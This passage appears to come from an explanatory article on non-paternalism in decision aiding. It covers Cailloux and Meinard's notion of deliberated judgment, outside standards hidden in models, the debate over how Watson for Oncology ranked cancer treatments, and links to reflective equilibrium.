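# Non-paternalism in decision aiding

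## What decision aiding is and why it needs a standard

Decision aiding is the practice of helping a person or organisation that has asked for help with a decision. The help can be questions, information, a mathematical model or a recommendation. In this field, non-paternalism is the requirement that the advice be guided by the judgment of the person who asked, rather than by a criterion that someone else applies. In *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, Cailloux and Meinard (2019) call this requirement non-paternalism and add that the judgment that matters is the one the person would hold after weighing the relevant arguments.

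The field grew out of operational research, the use of mathematics to plan complex operations. Tsoukiàs, in *From decision theory to decision aiding methodology*, traces operational research to just before the Second World War, in British army studies of a new radar system and attempts to break German codes. After the war, railways, airlines and electricity suppliers bought many such studies, and consulting firms grew up to sell them. Tsoukiàs reserves the term "decision aiding" for help that uses a formal language not tied to any particular subject. But a doctor discussing treatments with a patient faces the same question of whose judgment should count, and Tsoukiàs uses a patient as his running example.

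### From a request to a recommendation

The client asks for help and makes the decision. The analyst gives the help, and may be a consultant, a doctor or the designer of a software tool. In practice, though, the person who asks for help sometimes works for the person who decides. Meinard and Tsoukiàs (2018) use the same two roles in *On the rationality of Decision Aiding processes* and admit that this is a "profound simplification".

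Cailloux and Meinard invent a small case in which a man asks an analyst which vegetable to grow in his backyard. The analyst reduces the problem to ranking carrots, lettuce and pumpkins, and comes to believe that the client is ready to compare them on exactly two criteria. This takes six numbers, one for each vegetable on each criterion. The analyst adds up each vegetable's two scores, and carrots have the highest total. The analyst then turns the arithmetic into a sentence the client can examine, a step that is easy to leave out: carrots are a better choice than lettuce because they score this much on one criterion and that much on the other, which adds up to more than the total for lettuce. The recommendation is to grow carrots, and the sentence gives the client the reasoning behind it.

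Tsoukiàs describes the same process in terms of four products. The analyst and the client first describe the problem situation, including who has a problem, who decides and who will bear the consequences. They then agree on a problem formulation, which fixes the possible actions, the points of view for comparing them and the kind of answer the client expects. The evaluation model contains the scores and the rule for combining them. The final recommendation translates the model's result back into the client's everyday language.

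The importance of the formulation is easier to see when a transport company wants new buses than it is with three vegetables. Tsoukiàs lists three ways to state the company's problem: choose a supplier, one of the offers, or a combination of offers. A company that compares suppliers is already thinking about a long relationship with one of them. If it compares single offers, it has tacitly assumed that all the buses will come from one firm. The company chooses a formulation before doing any calculations, and that choice strongly influences what it buys.

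### Why the facts do not settle it

Cailloux and Meinard don't name the two criteria in the garden case. Suppose they are yield and ease of care, each scored out of ten (the numbers here are only for illustration).

| | Yield | Ease of care | Plain sum | Ease counts double | Yield counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrots | 7 | 6 | **13** | 19 | 20 |
| Lettuce | 4 | 8 | 12 | **20** | 16 |
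| Pumpkins | 9 | 3 | 12 | 15 | **21** |

Each rule for combining the six scores produces a different winner, even though the scores stay the same. Better measurements of soil or harvest would not help the analyst choose between the rules. The analyst lacks a standard, meaning a view about what counts as better, which in this case is a view about how much yield it is worth giving up for easier care.

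A real purchase shows the same thing with more data. In *Evaluation and Decision Models*, Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues retell the case of a Belgian engineering student they call Thierry. In 1993 he wanted a four-year-old car with a powerful engine, for daily use and the occasional race. He compared 14 models on five criteria, and a different car was best on each: the Toyota Corolla was cheapest, the Honda Civic accelerated fastest, the Ford Escort had the best pick-up in traffic, the Nissan Sunny had the best brakes and the Renault 19 held the road best. Thierry then rejected every car whose braking and road-holding he found unsatisfactory, including the Toyota and the Ford. A buyer who cared mainly about money would have kept the Toyota. Bouyssou and colleagues think it unlikely that everyone could agree on a single best car, even within one segment of the market, because buyers have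 different "value systems".

Thierry's standard shaped his data well before he compared any cars, so another buyer using the same magazines would have drawn up a different table. The magazines also rated comfort, finish and boot space, but he ignored these ratings. He calculated cost by assuming 12,000 kilometres a year for four years, and he left out the resale value because his driving style made an accident likely.

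The facts come close to settling a comparison when one option *dominates* another, which in decision theory means that it is at least as good on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. One of the Peugeot 309 models in Thierry's table is cheaper than the Renault 21, faster on both timings, and better on brakes and road-holding, so nobody with Thierry's five criteria has a reason to prefer the Renault. But this conclusion holds only for someone who accepts that those five criteria are the ones that matter. A buyer who wanted a comfortable car could reject it without making a mistake. Many options also tend to remain after the dominated ones are removed, and Tsoukiàs remarks that the remaining set can be so large as to be useless in practice.

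An analyst who only asks questions and supplies information, without recommending anything, has less influence on the client's decision but still has some. Some schools of decision aiding stop once the client has a clear formulation of the problem, and leave the solution to the client. Yet even a question can exclude options. Tsoukiàs points out that "where do you want to go this evening?" already excludes staying at home, and that a choice between classical music and jazz excludes silence. When analysts do recommend something, Meinard and Cailloux (2020) hold in *On justifying the norms underlying decision support* that norms "unavoidably" condition the recommendation. If they are right, an analyst who claims to have no standard is probably using one without having examined it.

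### Where the standard can come from

An analyst can use the client's first answer as the standard. If the man with the garden says "pumpkins", or says that yield is all he cares about, the analyst works from that. Cailloux and Meinard call such preferences "shallow", meaning that the client expressed them before considering arguments. They are easy to collect, and nobody can accuse the analyst of making them up. But the client may have overlooked something that he himself would find important. Perhaps he doesn't know how much of the bed a pumpkin plant takes up, and would drop the idea if he did.

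The analyst can instead supply the standard. Meinard and Tsoukiàs describe an "objectivist" form of decision aiding, in which the correct way to state and solve the problem is fixed before the conversation starts. This standard might come from a philosophical doctrine, such as the utilitarian view that one should maximise total happiness, or from the orders of the client's superior. If the client disagrees with the result, the analyst treats the disagreement as a shortcoming that the client should learn to correct. Such an analyst always has a definite answer and can protect the client from real errors, but the advice may rest on nothing the client believes.

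What Cailloux and Meinard call the client's deliberated judgment lies between these. It is the judgment he would reach after hearing the arguments for and against and weighing them by his own standards. It may be the same as his first answer, if the arguments don't change his mind. It is much harder to find out than a first answer, because the analyst never knows all the arguments that might sway the client and could not present them all to him anyway.

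Decision theorists divide the subject into three parts, which only partly match the divisions in these sources. Descriptive decision theory is the study of how people actually choose. Normative decision theory is about how a rational person ought to choose, usually expressed as axioms. These are conditions on choices, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C). Prescriptive decision theory is about what to advise a particular person, whose preferences may be incomplete or inconsistent and whose time is limited.

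Tsoukiàs applies all three approaches to a patient who has several possible diagnoses and several possible treatments, with uncertain outcomes. A normative analyst attaches a probability to each diagnosis, finds out how much the patient values each outcome and recommends the treatment with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probability. If the patient's preferences violate the axioms, the patient has to change them. A descriptive analyst applies the strategy that other people have followed in similar circumstances. Tsoukiàs classes both approaches as "exogenous" because their models of rational choice come from outside the patient's situation. Neither the axioms nor other patients' choices are this patient's own view. A prescriptive analyst looks for a way of reasoning that the patient already has, accepting that it may be valid for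 this case only.

Tsoukiàs adds a fourth approach, the constructive one, for clients who do not yet know what their problem is. For example, the diagnoses may be incomplete, or the patient may need a long holiday more than a treatment. The analyst and client build the problem and its solution together, and learn from each other. Deliberated judgment is closer to this approach than to the prescriptive one, because an argument the client hears for the first time can change his mind, so the judgment the analyst is looking for may not exist at the start.

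### Roy and the client who accepts the reasoning

The demand that advice should rest on reasoning the client shares predates the 2019 paper. Cailloux and Meinard trace it to Bernard Roy. *Bernard Roy* (Bouyssou and Vanderpooten, 2019) presents him as the pioneer of operational research in France. He worked first as a consultant and then as an academic specialising in decisions with several criteria. In a 1996 book on the methodology of decision aiding, Roy held that a good part of the analyst's work is to make sure that the client understands and accepts the reasoning behind the advice. On this view, a correct calculation is not enough if the client cannot follow it. Tsoukiàs similarly writes that the client should feel like the "owner" of the results.

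Roy had a theoretical reason for this as well as a practical one. In *Decision science or decision-aid science?* (1993), he argued that the models of operational research, unlike those of physics, can hardly be said to describe a reality independent of the people involved. Their results depend on how someone framed the problem and handled uncertainty, and on one or more value systems. He distinguished three paths that researchers had taken to give such results a meaning. On the realist path they look for descriptions of something that already exists, on the axiomatic path for norms from which to prescribe, and on the constructivist path for working hypotheses from which to recommend. A "decision science" in the strict sense would need the realist path, but Roy judged that the assumptions of that path had proved unusable in practice. If he was right, an analyst cannot defend a recommendation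 by pointing to a best decision that exists whatever the client thinks, so the defense depends much more on whether the client accepts the reasoning.

However, a client may accept an argument because it is the only one he has heard, or because the analyst is an expert and he is not. Cailloux and Meinard strengthen Roy's demand by requiring that the client still accept the reasoning after considering the counter-arguments.

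### Rationality and non-paternalism

They express this in two requirements. The first is rationality, by which they mean the ability to withstand counter-arguments. The idea comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, for whom an action or statement is rational if the person behind it can explain it and defend it against criticism. For Meinard and Tsoukiàs, who also start from Habermas, rationality is a matter of degree, and people make a decision more rational when they step back from what they do by habit, question some part of it, and change it so that they can answer their critics better. None of this requires people to obey axioms. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates transitivity, but Tsoukiàs observes that if "prefer" means "see more reasons in favour of", the reasons can form a cycle, and the person may be able to defend each step.

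Non-paternalism is the requirement that the judgments be the client's own, in the sense that "they do not reflect the application of any exogenous criterion". An exogenous criterion is an outside standard whose authority over the decision does not depend on the client accepting it. Cailloux and Meinard chose the label for brevity, and it does not exactly match the everyday sense of "paternalism", which is overriding someone's will for that person's own good.

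In the garden example, an analyst who writes down "pumpkins" because the client said so, and asks nothing further, neglects rationality. An analyst who insists on lettuce because a nutrition guideline ranks it first, regardless of what the client thinks of the guideline, breaks the rule against outside standards. The analyst may still mention the guideline as one argument among others. If the client finds it convincing, and still does after hearing the counter-arguments, it has become part of his own judgment and the advice can rest on it. Cailloux and Meinard treat expected utility theory in the same way. Its defenders may well say that clients will find its arguments persuasive, which can be tested by presenting clients with both those arguments and the counter-arguments.

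The two requirements are norms too, and Cailloux and Meinard acknowledge that an analyst who uses their approach has to accept both as sound. The analyst therefore brings a conviction that a judgment should be able to survive criticism, which a client who prefers to rely on intuition might question. In 2020, Meinard and Cailloux addressed this problem in its general form and proposed practical rules to help an analyst and client decide together whether to adopt a given norm. They hope to give the client a good reason to think that he decides better with help than without it. This was still a hope in 2019, when they wrote in a largely theoretical paper that the framework would fulfil its promises only if someone developed empirical applications.

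## What counts as an outside standard

The nutrition guideline from the garden example is an outside standard if the analyst imposes it, but part of the gardener's own judgment if he accepts it on reflection. Its wording is the same in both cases, so whether it is an outside standard depends on the source of its authority, not its content. A criterion is an outside standard if the advice would stay the same even if the client heard the arguments for the criterion and still rejected it.

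A standard can be an outside one even when analyst and client agree on it. A doctor who ranks treatments by survival for every patient will satisfy those who want to live as long as possible, but only by luck, because the doctor would give the same ranking to a patient who wanted something else.

A criterion can also become an outside standard even if the client proposed it. Meinard and Tsoukiàs describe a client who wants the smallest number of ambulance stations from which an ambulance can reach every village within a set number of minutes. He stated that goal himself, but he and the analyst both treat it as beyond question, and he then only supplies data such as average speeds and usable roads. If he begins to doubt the time limit halfway through and the analyst keeps to it anyway, his earlier request has become an outside standard.

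### Facts, limits and requests

Facts don't depend on the client's acceptance either. If a treatment gives patients 24 months of life on average, that is true whatever a patient believes, and a doctor who corrects a patient's mistake about the number imposes nothing on him. Unlike a standard, however, a fact alone does not rank anything. "Treatment A is more effective" contains a criterion, even though it sounds like a fact, because a treatment can only be more effective at achieving some particular result.

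Laws and budgets restrict the options. An analyst who rules out a pesticide because it is illegal, or a tractor because the client cannot afford it, leaves the client free to think that it would have been the best choice. Some rules go further and prescribe how to value the options that remain. In the French department of Ille-et-Vilaine, the local administration hires consultants to plan the management of natural areas it owns. Meinard and Tsoukiàs report that the contracts include requirements written by an outside body, the Botanical Conservatory, which neither the consultants nor the administration may question. These requirements specify which plants and habitats to study, which methods to use, and how to value and prioritise the findings. The requirement on how to value and prioritise the findings is an outside standard, even though it appears in the same contracts as ordinary limits.

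A client can also ask the analyst to supply a criterion. The gardener might say that he knows nothing about nutrition and wants to follow whatever nutritionists recommend. Their guideline then has authority because he asked for it, and it loses that authority if he changes his mind. The analyst has to tell him what the guideline rewards so that he can judge whether to keep using it.

### From goals to hidden weights

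The most familiar outside standards are substantive goals, such as living as long as possible or making the most money. These goals are easy to recognise, and a client who doesn't share one can object to it.

A formal axiom is harder to recognise as an outside standard because it leaves the client free to want anything and only restricts how his preferences fit together. Tsoukiàs describes classical decision theory as giving every problem the same form, which is to maximise a function of the outcomes. One common axiom is completeness, which requires that for any two options a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. But a patient may be unable to compare six more months of life with less pain, and still not regard them as equally good. If an analyst presses him for a number, he will give one, but it may not reflect anything he thinks. Cailloux and Meinard think the early tests of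 whether people accept such axioms are inconclusive.

Social expectations can be outside standards too. If a local politician cares about what voters expect of her, their expectations are among her own reasons. They become an outside standard if the analyst holds her to them after she has decided, on reflection, to disappoint the voters.

Weights hidden in a model are the hardest to notice. Any score that combines several criteria contains weights, even a plain sum, which treats a point on one criterion as worth a point on another. A criterion the modeller left out has a weight of zero. The client can't object to these weights because he sees only the ranking.

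### Two treatments, three rankings

Suppose a pianist with cancer can choose between two treatments. Treatment A gives 24 months of life on average and treatment B gives 18 (these and later numbers are invented). A doctor who ranks treatments by expected months of life puts A first.

But A has worse side effects, so the doctor may prefer to adjust the months for their quality. A quality weight is a number, usually between 0, for a state no better than being dead, and 1, for full health. Multiplying the months by the weight gives an equivalent number of months in full health. If population surveys give average weights of 0.8 for life on A and 0.9 for life on B, then A is worth 24 × 0.8 = 19.2 months and B is worth 18 × 0.9 = 16.2, so A still comes first.

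The pianist agrees with the average about B. But A would numb his fingers, and after thinking about it he gives life on A a weight of 0.5. For him, 24 months on A are only as good as 12 in full health.

| Standard | Treatment A | Treatment B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months alone | 24 | 18 | A |
| Population-average weights (0.8 and 0.9) | 19.2 | 16.2 | A |
| The pianist's own weights (0.5 and 0.9) | 12 | 16.2 | **B** |

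The medical evidence is the same in every row. If a patient weights life on B at 0.9, A ranks higher only if he weights life on A above 0.675, which is 16.2 divided by 24. The doctor cannot learn from a clinical trial whether the pianist's weight for A is above or below that number. Ranking by months alone does not avoid the choice of weights, since it gives the same order as assigning both treatments a weight of 1.

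The average weights are a reasonable first guess about a patient whom the doctor has not yet asked. They become an outside standard if the doctor keeps using 0.8 after the pianist has considered the matter and said 0.5. The doctor is then putting other people's judgment ahead of the pianist's, even though the average may seem fairer to patients than a doctor's opinion because it comes from ordinary people.

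Even if the formula uses the pianist's own weights, it may not reflect his preferences. Multiplying months by a constant weight counts every month on a treatment equally. If his daughter is getting married in 20 months, he may prefer A because it gives him a better chance of being there. A doctor who then insists on B because it has the higher score is replacing the pianist's judgment with the formula.

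### McDougall and the ranking of cancer treatments

In *Computer knows best?*, the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall (2019) found a standard of this kind in Watson for Oncology, a system IBM marketed to cancer doctors in the 2010s. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it, and it drew on more than 300 journals and 200 textbooks. The system extracted a patient's age, type and stage of cancer, test results and other illnesses from the medical record, and the doctor checked these details and filled in any that were missing. It then listed treatments in green (recommended), amber (to consider) and red (not recommended), ordered using statistics for disease-free survival.

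McDougall interprets this order as serving a single value, the longest possible life, which the patient had no part in choosing. Some patients with a terminal disease want more chemotherapy, while others choose palliative care. She also objects that the system did not prompt doctor or patient to notice that a value was involved, so they could mistake the treatment at the top of the list for the correct answer. Even a patient who wanted only to live as long as possible might have had reason to reject the order, because disease-free survival is the time a patient lives without the cancer coming back, and a treatment can lengthen that time without lengthening life.

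One defense is that the patient's values come in afterwards, when the doctor goes through the list with him, and the system did give doctors information on side effects for that conversation. McDougall replies that this reduces the patient to reacting to a ranking that his values should have driven from the start. Her argument is based on respect for autonomy, and she does not measure how far a ranked list sways patients. If patients changed the order as readily as they would have made their own list, the practical harm would be small, though a red label on the treatment someone prefers seems likely to have some effect.

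She calls her remedy value-flexible design, meaning systems that can take in each patient's values. An existing method, value-sensitive design, builds human values into technology, but she found that it mostly concerned values shared by a whole community. As a precedent she cites an urban planning simulation whose designers decided not to favour or exclude any group's values in advance, and let each group evaluate the plans by what it cared about. A value-flexible program would ask the pianist how much the use of his fingers matters to him before ranking his options.

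In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci replied to McDougall with three objections. The first, that Watson was machine learning and not AI, matters little here, since a ranking by survival raises the same question whatever software produces it. The second is that McDougall generalises from one version of one product. Di Nucci thinks machine learning systems could take account of patients' individual values, and do it better than overworked oncologists. This is a fair point about what such systems might become, but in making it he concedes that they ought to do what McDougall asks. The third is that Watson only gives evidence-based advice, and the doctor and patient still make the decision.

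Di Nucci's final worry is hard to reconcile with his second objection. He fears that if the patient's point of view enters the calculation, the advice may become opaque and no longer purely medical. When the interviewer in DataEthics' *Bioethics professor it is about finding the middle ground* asked whether Watson should therefore leave out the patient's values, Di Nucci said yes. But a ranking cannot be purely medical, because putting one treatment above another requires a view about what matters more. A table of survival times and side effects comes close to plain evidence. Di Nucci's distinction between advice and decision would be a much better defence of an unranked table than of a list in three colours.

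He is right about opacity, though. If a program blended the pianist's weight into a single score, his doctor could not tell how much of the result came from the trials and how much from the pianist. The program could avoid this by showing the months and the weights separately, as in the table above. Di Nucci also observes that doctors have always been able to put undue pressure on patients by the way they give advice. A survival ranking in a doctor's head is as much an outside standard as one in a computer, and McDougall admits that doctors often fall short of the ideal of sharing decisions with patients.

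In her reply, *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) denied that she was predicting a catastrophe and repeated that such systems bring opportunities as well as risks. In *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, Debrabander and Mertes (2021) distinguished how Watson presented its results, which might affect a patient's ability to make his own decision, from how it produced its knowledge, which might affect his ability to act on one. They proposed measuring Watson's effect on autonomy by value-congruence, the match between what patients choose and what they value, which researchers already use to assess patient decision aids. The result would depend on when patients were asked about their values. If the pianist stated his before he learned about the numbness, even a perfect match would reveal little about whether his choice fit the values he held afterwards.

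### What an analyst refuses to question

McDougall objects to a standard that a designer fixed before the patient arrived. Meinard and Tsoukiàs ask more generally what an analyst treats as settled before the work begins. They start from Habermas, who found three models of action in sociology and philosophy. In the strategic model, people act on objective facts. In the norm-regulated model, they follow expectations they consider legitimate. In the dramaturgic model, they present their inner life to an audience.

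Habermas noticed that people also use these models themselves to answer their critics. Someone accused of ignoring the facts defends the truth of his beliefs, someone accused of neglecting a duty defends the rightness of his conduct, and someone accused of insincerity defends his truthfulness. Habermas's fourth model, communicative action, describes people who can use any of these defenses and can change what they do when a defense fails. He calls questioning one's own habits in this way "thematization".

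Meinard and Tsoukiàs use this to derive four conceptions of rationality, which differ in what a person exempts from examination. They called the exempt part a "fixed point" in an earlier draft. Each conception has a matching approach to decision aiding, which they illustrate with the ambulance problem.

| Approach | What the analyst does not question | What gives way in a conflict | The ambulance problem |
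|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivist | An objectively correct problem and solution | The client's feelings and sense of duty | Calculate the fewest stations that meet the time limit |
| Conformist | What others legitimately expect of the client | The client's feelings and apparent facts | Find out what the public accepted in other regions and propose something similar |
| Adjustive | The client's needs, preferences and values | Supposed truths and norms | Match the client's priorities between areas, and between service and cost |
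| Reflexive | Nothing | Whatever fails to withstand criticism | Ask whether the problem is really about stations |

Meinard and Tsoukiàs mention "exogenous standards" only in connection with the objectivist approach. By the definition used here, a conformist analyst also applies one, because he discards the client's view when it clashes with what others expect. Their real example of a conformist approach is milder. French law requires an action plan for every site in Natura 2000, a European network of protected areas, but the plan may contain only voluntary measures. Consultants therefore look for measures that the people concerned will support. A local government that wants a workable plan has its own reason to care about that support.

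An adjustive analyst takes the client's values as given. This avoids imposing an outside standard but may leave the client with a poorly considered first answer. Meinard and Tsoukiàs allow for a variant in which the analyst works from the client's informed preferences instead. When the department of Gironde asked for help in 2014, it had run a water policy since 1999 without formally stating the policy's purpose. Its staff had only a vague idea of their aims, and the consultants helped to clarify and rank those aims.

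The reflexive approach is the closest to deliberated judgment. In 2016 the department of Charente-Maritime wanted a strategy for its vulnerable natural areas, and first described the task by pointing to what other departments had done. The analyst saw that the department had not decided what the policy was meant to achieve or how it related to its other environmental policies, so the analyst and the department restated the problem together. This approach takes more time and gives the analyst more chances to steer the client. In the ambulance case, a reflexive analyst might suggest that the client's real concern is to make some residents feel looked after. That suggestion is an argument like any other, but if the analyst built the plan around it against the client's considered view, the analyst would again be bringing in an outside standard.

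Meinard and Tsoukiàs tell analysts to choose an approach by looking for the dominant constraint, so they don't recommend the reflexive approach for every case. They consider the objectivist approach appropriate where outside experts have the authority to impose methods and approve the results, the conformist approach where roles and governance are fixed, and the adjustive approach where the client's own initiative has priority over everything else. This is more permissive than a general ban on outside standards. It fits with non-paternalism only if one treats the experts' authority as a limit on the analyst's work, like a budget, and not as a reason for the client to change his mind.

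They also claim that the same tool can serve any of the four approaches. Cost-benefit analysis, which expresses the effects of a project in money and adds them up, seems to suit objectivists, and an analyst can use it because the law requires it, with criteria from an official manual. An analyst can also use it by copying successful studies from other countries, or let the client decide how heavily to discount future benefits. A reflexive analyst might run it once to see whether there is a clear winner from that point of view, and discuss alternative versions with the client. Conversely, a company president who has admired Soft Systems Methodology since university can impose it on everyone, even though it is a method for exploring a messy problem through discussion.

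These examples are invented, so they show that such uses are possible, not that every tool is equally adaptable. A client can change the discount rate in a cost-benefit analysis. On McDougall's account, the patient had no comparable way to change Watson's ranking. A doctor could still have treated Watson's list reflexively, as one view among several, but would have had to supply the patient's values without help from the system.

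### The client who wants "the best"

Some clients don't want to discuss criteria. Suppose the pianist says, "Just give me the best treatment." He seems to be asking for a standard independent of him, and an analyst who supplies one seems to be doing as he asked.

Neither treatment dominates the other, since A is better on months and B on quality. For such cases, Tsoukiàs explains, even "better compromise" has no precise mathematical definition. Some methods combine the criteria into one function. Others, called outranking methods, count one option as at least as good as another if a weighted majority of the criteria supports it and no strong minority opposes it. Both kinds need weights, and someone has to choose them. Clímaco (2003), in *A critical reflection on optimal decision*, criticizes more broadly how central utility and the optimum became in modern thinking about decisions, and argues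 for a constructivist perspective instead.

The doctor therefore has to find out what the pianist means by "best". He may mean the treatment that best fits his own values, though he hasn't yet worked out what they are. A survival ranking does not answer that question. Or he may believe that medicine has already established which treatment is best for everyone. The doctor can correct this false belief by telling him that people who accept the same evidence choose differently.

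He may also mean that he trusts the doctor's priorities more than his own. He has then given the doctor's criterion its authority, so it is not an outside standard as long as he can take that authority back. If he refuses to hear about numb fingers before he agrees, the advice falls short of the other requirement, rationality, because nobody knows whether he would still trust the doctor's priorities if he had heard. The doctor could at least tell him that the ranking is based on months and leaves out the effect on his hands, and ask whether he still wants to go by it.

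## The judgment a client would hold after hearing the arguments

The pianist might stop trusting his doctor's priorities if he heard an argument he has not yet heard. Cailloux and Meinard formally define the judgment a client would hold after hearing the arguments, so that an analyst can make claims about it and check them with the client.

### Arguments as the client sees them

The definition begins with a topic, the set of propositions on which the client wants to take a stance. A patient's topic might contain "I should take treatment A" and "I should take treatment B". An argument is anything that can support one of these propositions or make such support ineffective, from a few words to a long chain of reasoning.

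Cailloux and Meinard then imagine the set of all arguments that people could use to make up their minds about the topic. On a pragmatic reading, these are the arguments available around the time of the decision, so the deliberated judgment can change when, for example, researchers publish a new trial. On an idealistic reading, they are all the arguments that anyone could ever raise, including undiscovered ones, so the judgment is permanently fixed. Cailloux and Meinard expect practitioners to use the pragmatic reading. Even then, an analyst knows only some of the arguments, partly because people can word each one in many ways. The wording can matter because the preferences people express in complex problems depend heavily on the exact phrasing of the questions, as Cailloux notes in *About me*.

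An analyst can find some of the arguments by examining each step of the reasoning behind the recommendation. In *Argument Schemes and Critical Questions for Decision Aiding Process*, Ouerdane, Maudet and Tsoukiàs split a comparison of two options into steps and list the questions a client could raise at each one. If the analyst prefers an option because it wins on most criteria, the client can ask whether the criteria are equally important, whether one is missing, or whether two of them are really the same.

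An argument *supports* a proposition if the client thinks that the argument, if sound, would be a reason to accept the proposition. A patient can agree that "A gives me six more months" supports taking A and still think that a stronger consideration defeats it.

One argument *trumps* another when the client thinks it makes the other ineffective. Researchers in formal argumentation theory, a branch of artificial intelligence, usually take it as given which arguments attack which, and some of them add the person's values afterwards. Cailloux and Meinard rely only on the client's view instead, because they want to find out what a particular person thinks. They also require a trumping argument to be strong enough to defeat its target. If the client finds two conflicting arguments plausible but neither strong enough to defeat the other, neither trumps.

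People change their minds, so Cailloux and Meinard introduce *perspectives*. A perspective covers everything that affects how the client would react to arguments at a given moment, including the arguments he has in mind, his mood and what he has forgotten. They use the concept only to distinguish what the client thinks at some moment from what he would think at every moment, and they don't claim that anyone could describe or measure a perspective.

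| Symbol | In words |
|---|---|
| T | The topic |
| S* | All the arguments that bear on the topic |
| s ⇝ t | The client regards argument s as supporting proposition t |
| s₂ ▷∃ s₁ | In at least one perspective, s₂ trumps s₁ |
| s₂ ⋫∃ s₁ | In at least one perspective, s₂ does not trump s₁ |
| s₂ ▷∀ s₁ | In every perspective, s₂ trumps s₁ |
| s₂ ⋫∀ s₁ | In no perspective does s₂ trump s₁ |

Suppose one option is better than another on every criterion the analyst listed, but it is less fair, and the client cares about fairness, which the list omits. The fairness objection then trumps the argument from the list. If the client later stops caring about fairness, the objection has trumped that argument in some perspectives but not in all.

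An argument is *decisive* if no argument trumps it in any perspective. A proposition is *justifiable* if at least one decisive argument supports it. It is *untenable* if, for every argument that supports it, some decisive argument trumps that argument in every perspective. The client's deliberated judgment is the set of justifiable propositions in the topic.

Cailloux and Meinard call a proposition "justifiable" rather than "justified" because the client may currently reject it, having never heard the decisive argument for it. They still attribute the judgment to the client because the argument is decisive by the client's own standards. Philosophers dispute whether a judgment can be someone's own before they reach it.

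### From the weather forecast to the hospital

In one example, a man thinks it will rain tomorrow because the weather forecast predicts it. He also thinks that forecasts are often wrong, and in at least one perspective this trumps his reason for expecting rain. But he would accept the reply that forecasts are right more often than wrong, and nothing ever trumps that reply for him.

The original argument is not decisive, because something trumps it at least once. But the man can build a longer argument from the same parts: the forecast predicts rain, and although it may be mistaken, forecasts are right more often than wrong, so the prediction is a good enough reason to expect rain. This argument already answers the objection. If nothing trumps it, "it will rain tomorrow" belongs to his deliberated judgment, even if he would deny it to someone who asked without mentioning the longer argument.

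A medical decision can have the same structure. Suppose a woman, like the pianist, has to choose between two treatments that give 24 and 18 months of life on average. Treatment A gives her six more months, which is an argument for taking it. But it also requires hospital stays totalling six months, and she thinks the extra time is worth nothing to her if she has to spend that long in hospital. Her argument about the hospital stays therefore trumps the argument that A gives her more time.

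Her doctor then mentions that the hospital that offers treatment A is around the corner from her sister's flat. She realises that her sister could sit with her every day, and that time with her sister is the main reason she wants to live longer. For her, this trumps the hospital argument. If nothing trumps it in turn, and she would also stand by the combined argument (six more months, many of them in hospital, but with her sister there), "I should take treatment A" is part of her deliberated judgment. A patient who doesn't get on with her sister could hear the same facts and reach the opposite judgment.

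The chain can also continue. If the sister is about to move abroad, the visits won't happen and the hospital argument regains its force. If nothing then trumps the hospital argument in any perspective, and it always trumps the argument from six more months, she can no longer defend A on the ground of those months. Taking A is still not untenable if she has another good argument for it, such as that it spares her an operation.

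Suppose that there is no sister, and that the hospital argument overwhelms her when she is tired but seems weak after a good night's sleep. The argument from six more months is not decisive, because the hospital argument trumps it on some days. Taking A is not untenable either, because on other days the hospital argument doesn't trump it. If there are no other arguments, the proposition is neither justifiable nor untenable, and her deliberated judgment includes no position on A.

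### When incompatible propositions are both justifiable

In another version of the weather example, one forecast predicts rain and another predicts a dry day. The man finds both sources equally credible and considers nothing else relevant. Neither forecast trumps the other, so both arguments are decisive. Both "it will rain" and "it will not rain" are therefore justifiable, so his deliberated judgment contains a contradiction.

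Cailloux and Meinard accept this result. The man knows that it can't both rain and not rain, but he has no means of deciding between the two propositions, much as scientists can find two incompatible hypotheses plausible. If "I should take A" and "I should take B" are both justifiable for a patient, an analyst who reports only A hides half of the patient's judgment. Cailloux and Meinard consider it part of the analyst's job to reveal that the arguments support incompatible options equally well. The analyst may then suggest a way to break the tie, which becomes one more argument for the patient to weigh.

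### Goodman, Rawls and reflective equilibrium

Cailloux and Meinard took their central idea from reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their general principles and their particular judgments until the two agree. *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) credits the method to Nelson Goodman, who used it to justify rules of deduction and induction, and the name to John Rawls, who brought the method into ethics. In Goodman's 1955 account, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Reflective Equilibrium*, people correct a rule when it leads to a conclusion they refuse to accept, and give up a conclusion when it breaks a rule they refuse to correct. Goodman held that the resulting agreement is the only justification needed for either.

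Rawls distinguished two versions of reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, a person looks for principles that fit the judgments she already has and makes only small corrections. In the wide version, she considers every principle she might plausibly adopt, "together with all relevant philosophical arguments", and may change her mind radically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls doubted that anyone could ever finish this process, and saw comparing a few familiar views as a step in the right direction.

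Deliberated judgment resembles the wide version in that it takes in all the arguments and leaves the client's starting point open to revision. But it doesn't require principles. The man with the garden can have a deliberated judgment about carrots without holding any general principle about vegetables. Deliberated judgment doesn't require coherence either, as in the example of the two forecasts.

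Rawls also begins by setting some judgments aside. The course handout *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007) lists what he excludes, including judgments people make when frightened and judgments from which they stand to gain or lose. That may be sensible for a theory of justice, but it would rule out nearly everything a client thinks about his own decision. A cancer patient, for example, is often frightened and always has something to lose. Cailloux and Meinard exclude no judgments at the start, and rely on the client hearing the arguments to correct any that fear has distorted.

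The handout also quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's worry that a method of considering every view and every argument seems to amount to the truism that people should decide by weighing the arguments. Deliberated judgment would face the same objection if it were only a recommendation to think hard, but Cailloux and Meinard also specify what would make an analyst's claim about the client's judgment wrong.

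Rawls conceded that one person might have several equilibria, and that the "course of reflection itself" might influence which one she reaches. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) describes a computational model of that course, in which a simulated person alternately revises her commitments and her theory. According to the DebateLab@KIT page *computational philosophy projects*, this process always comes to rest. Cailloux and Meinard's definition refers to all perspectives at once, however the client arrived at them, rather than to a process of revision. This makes the judgment hard to observe.

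### How an analyst can test a claim about the client

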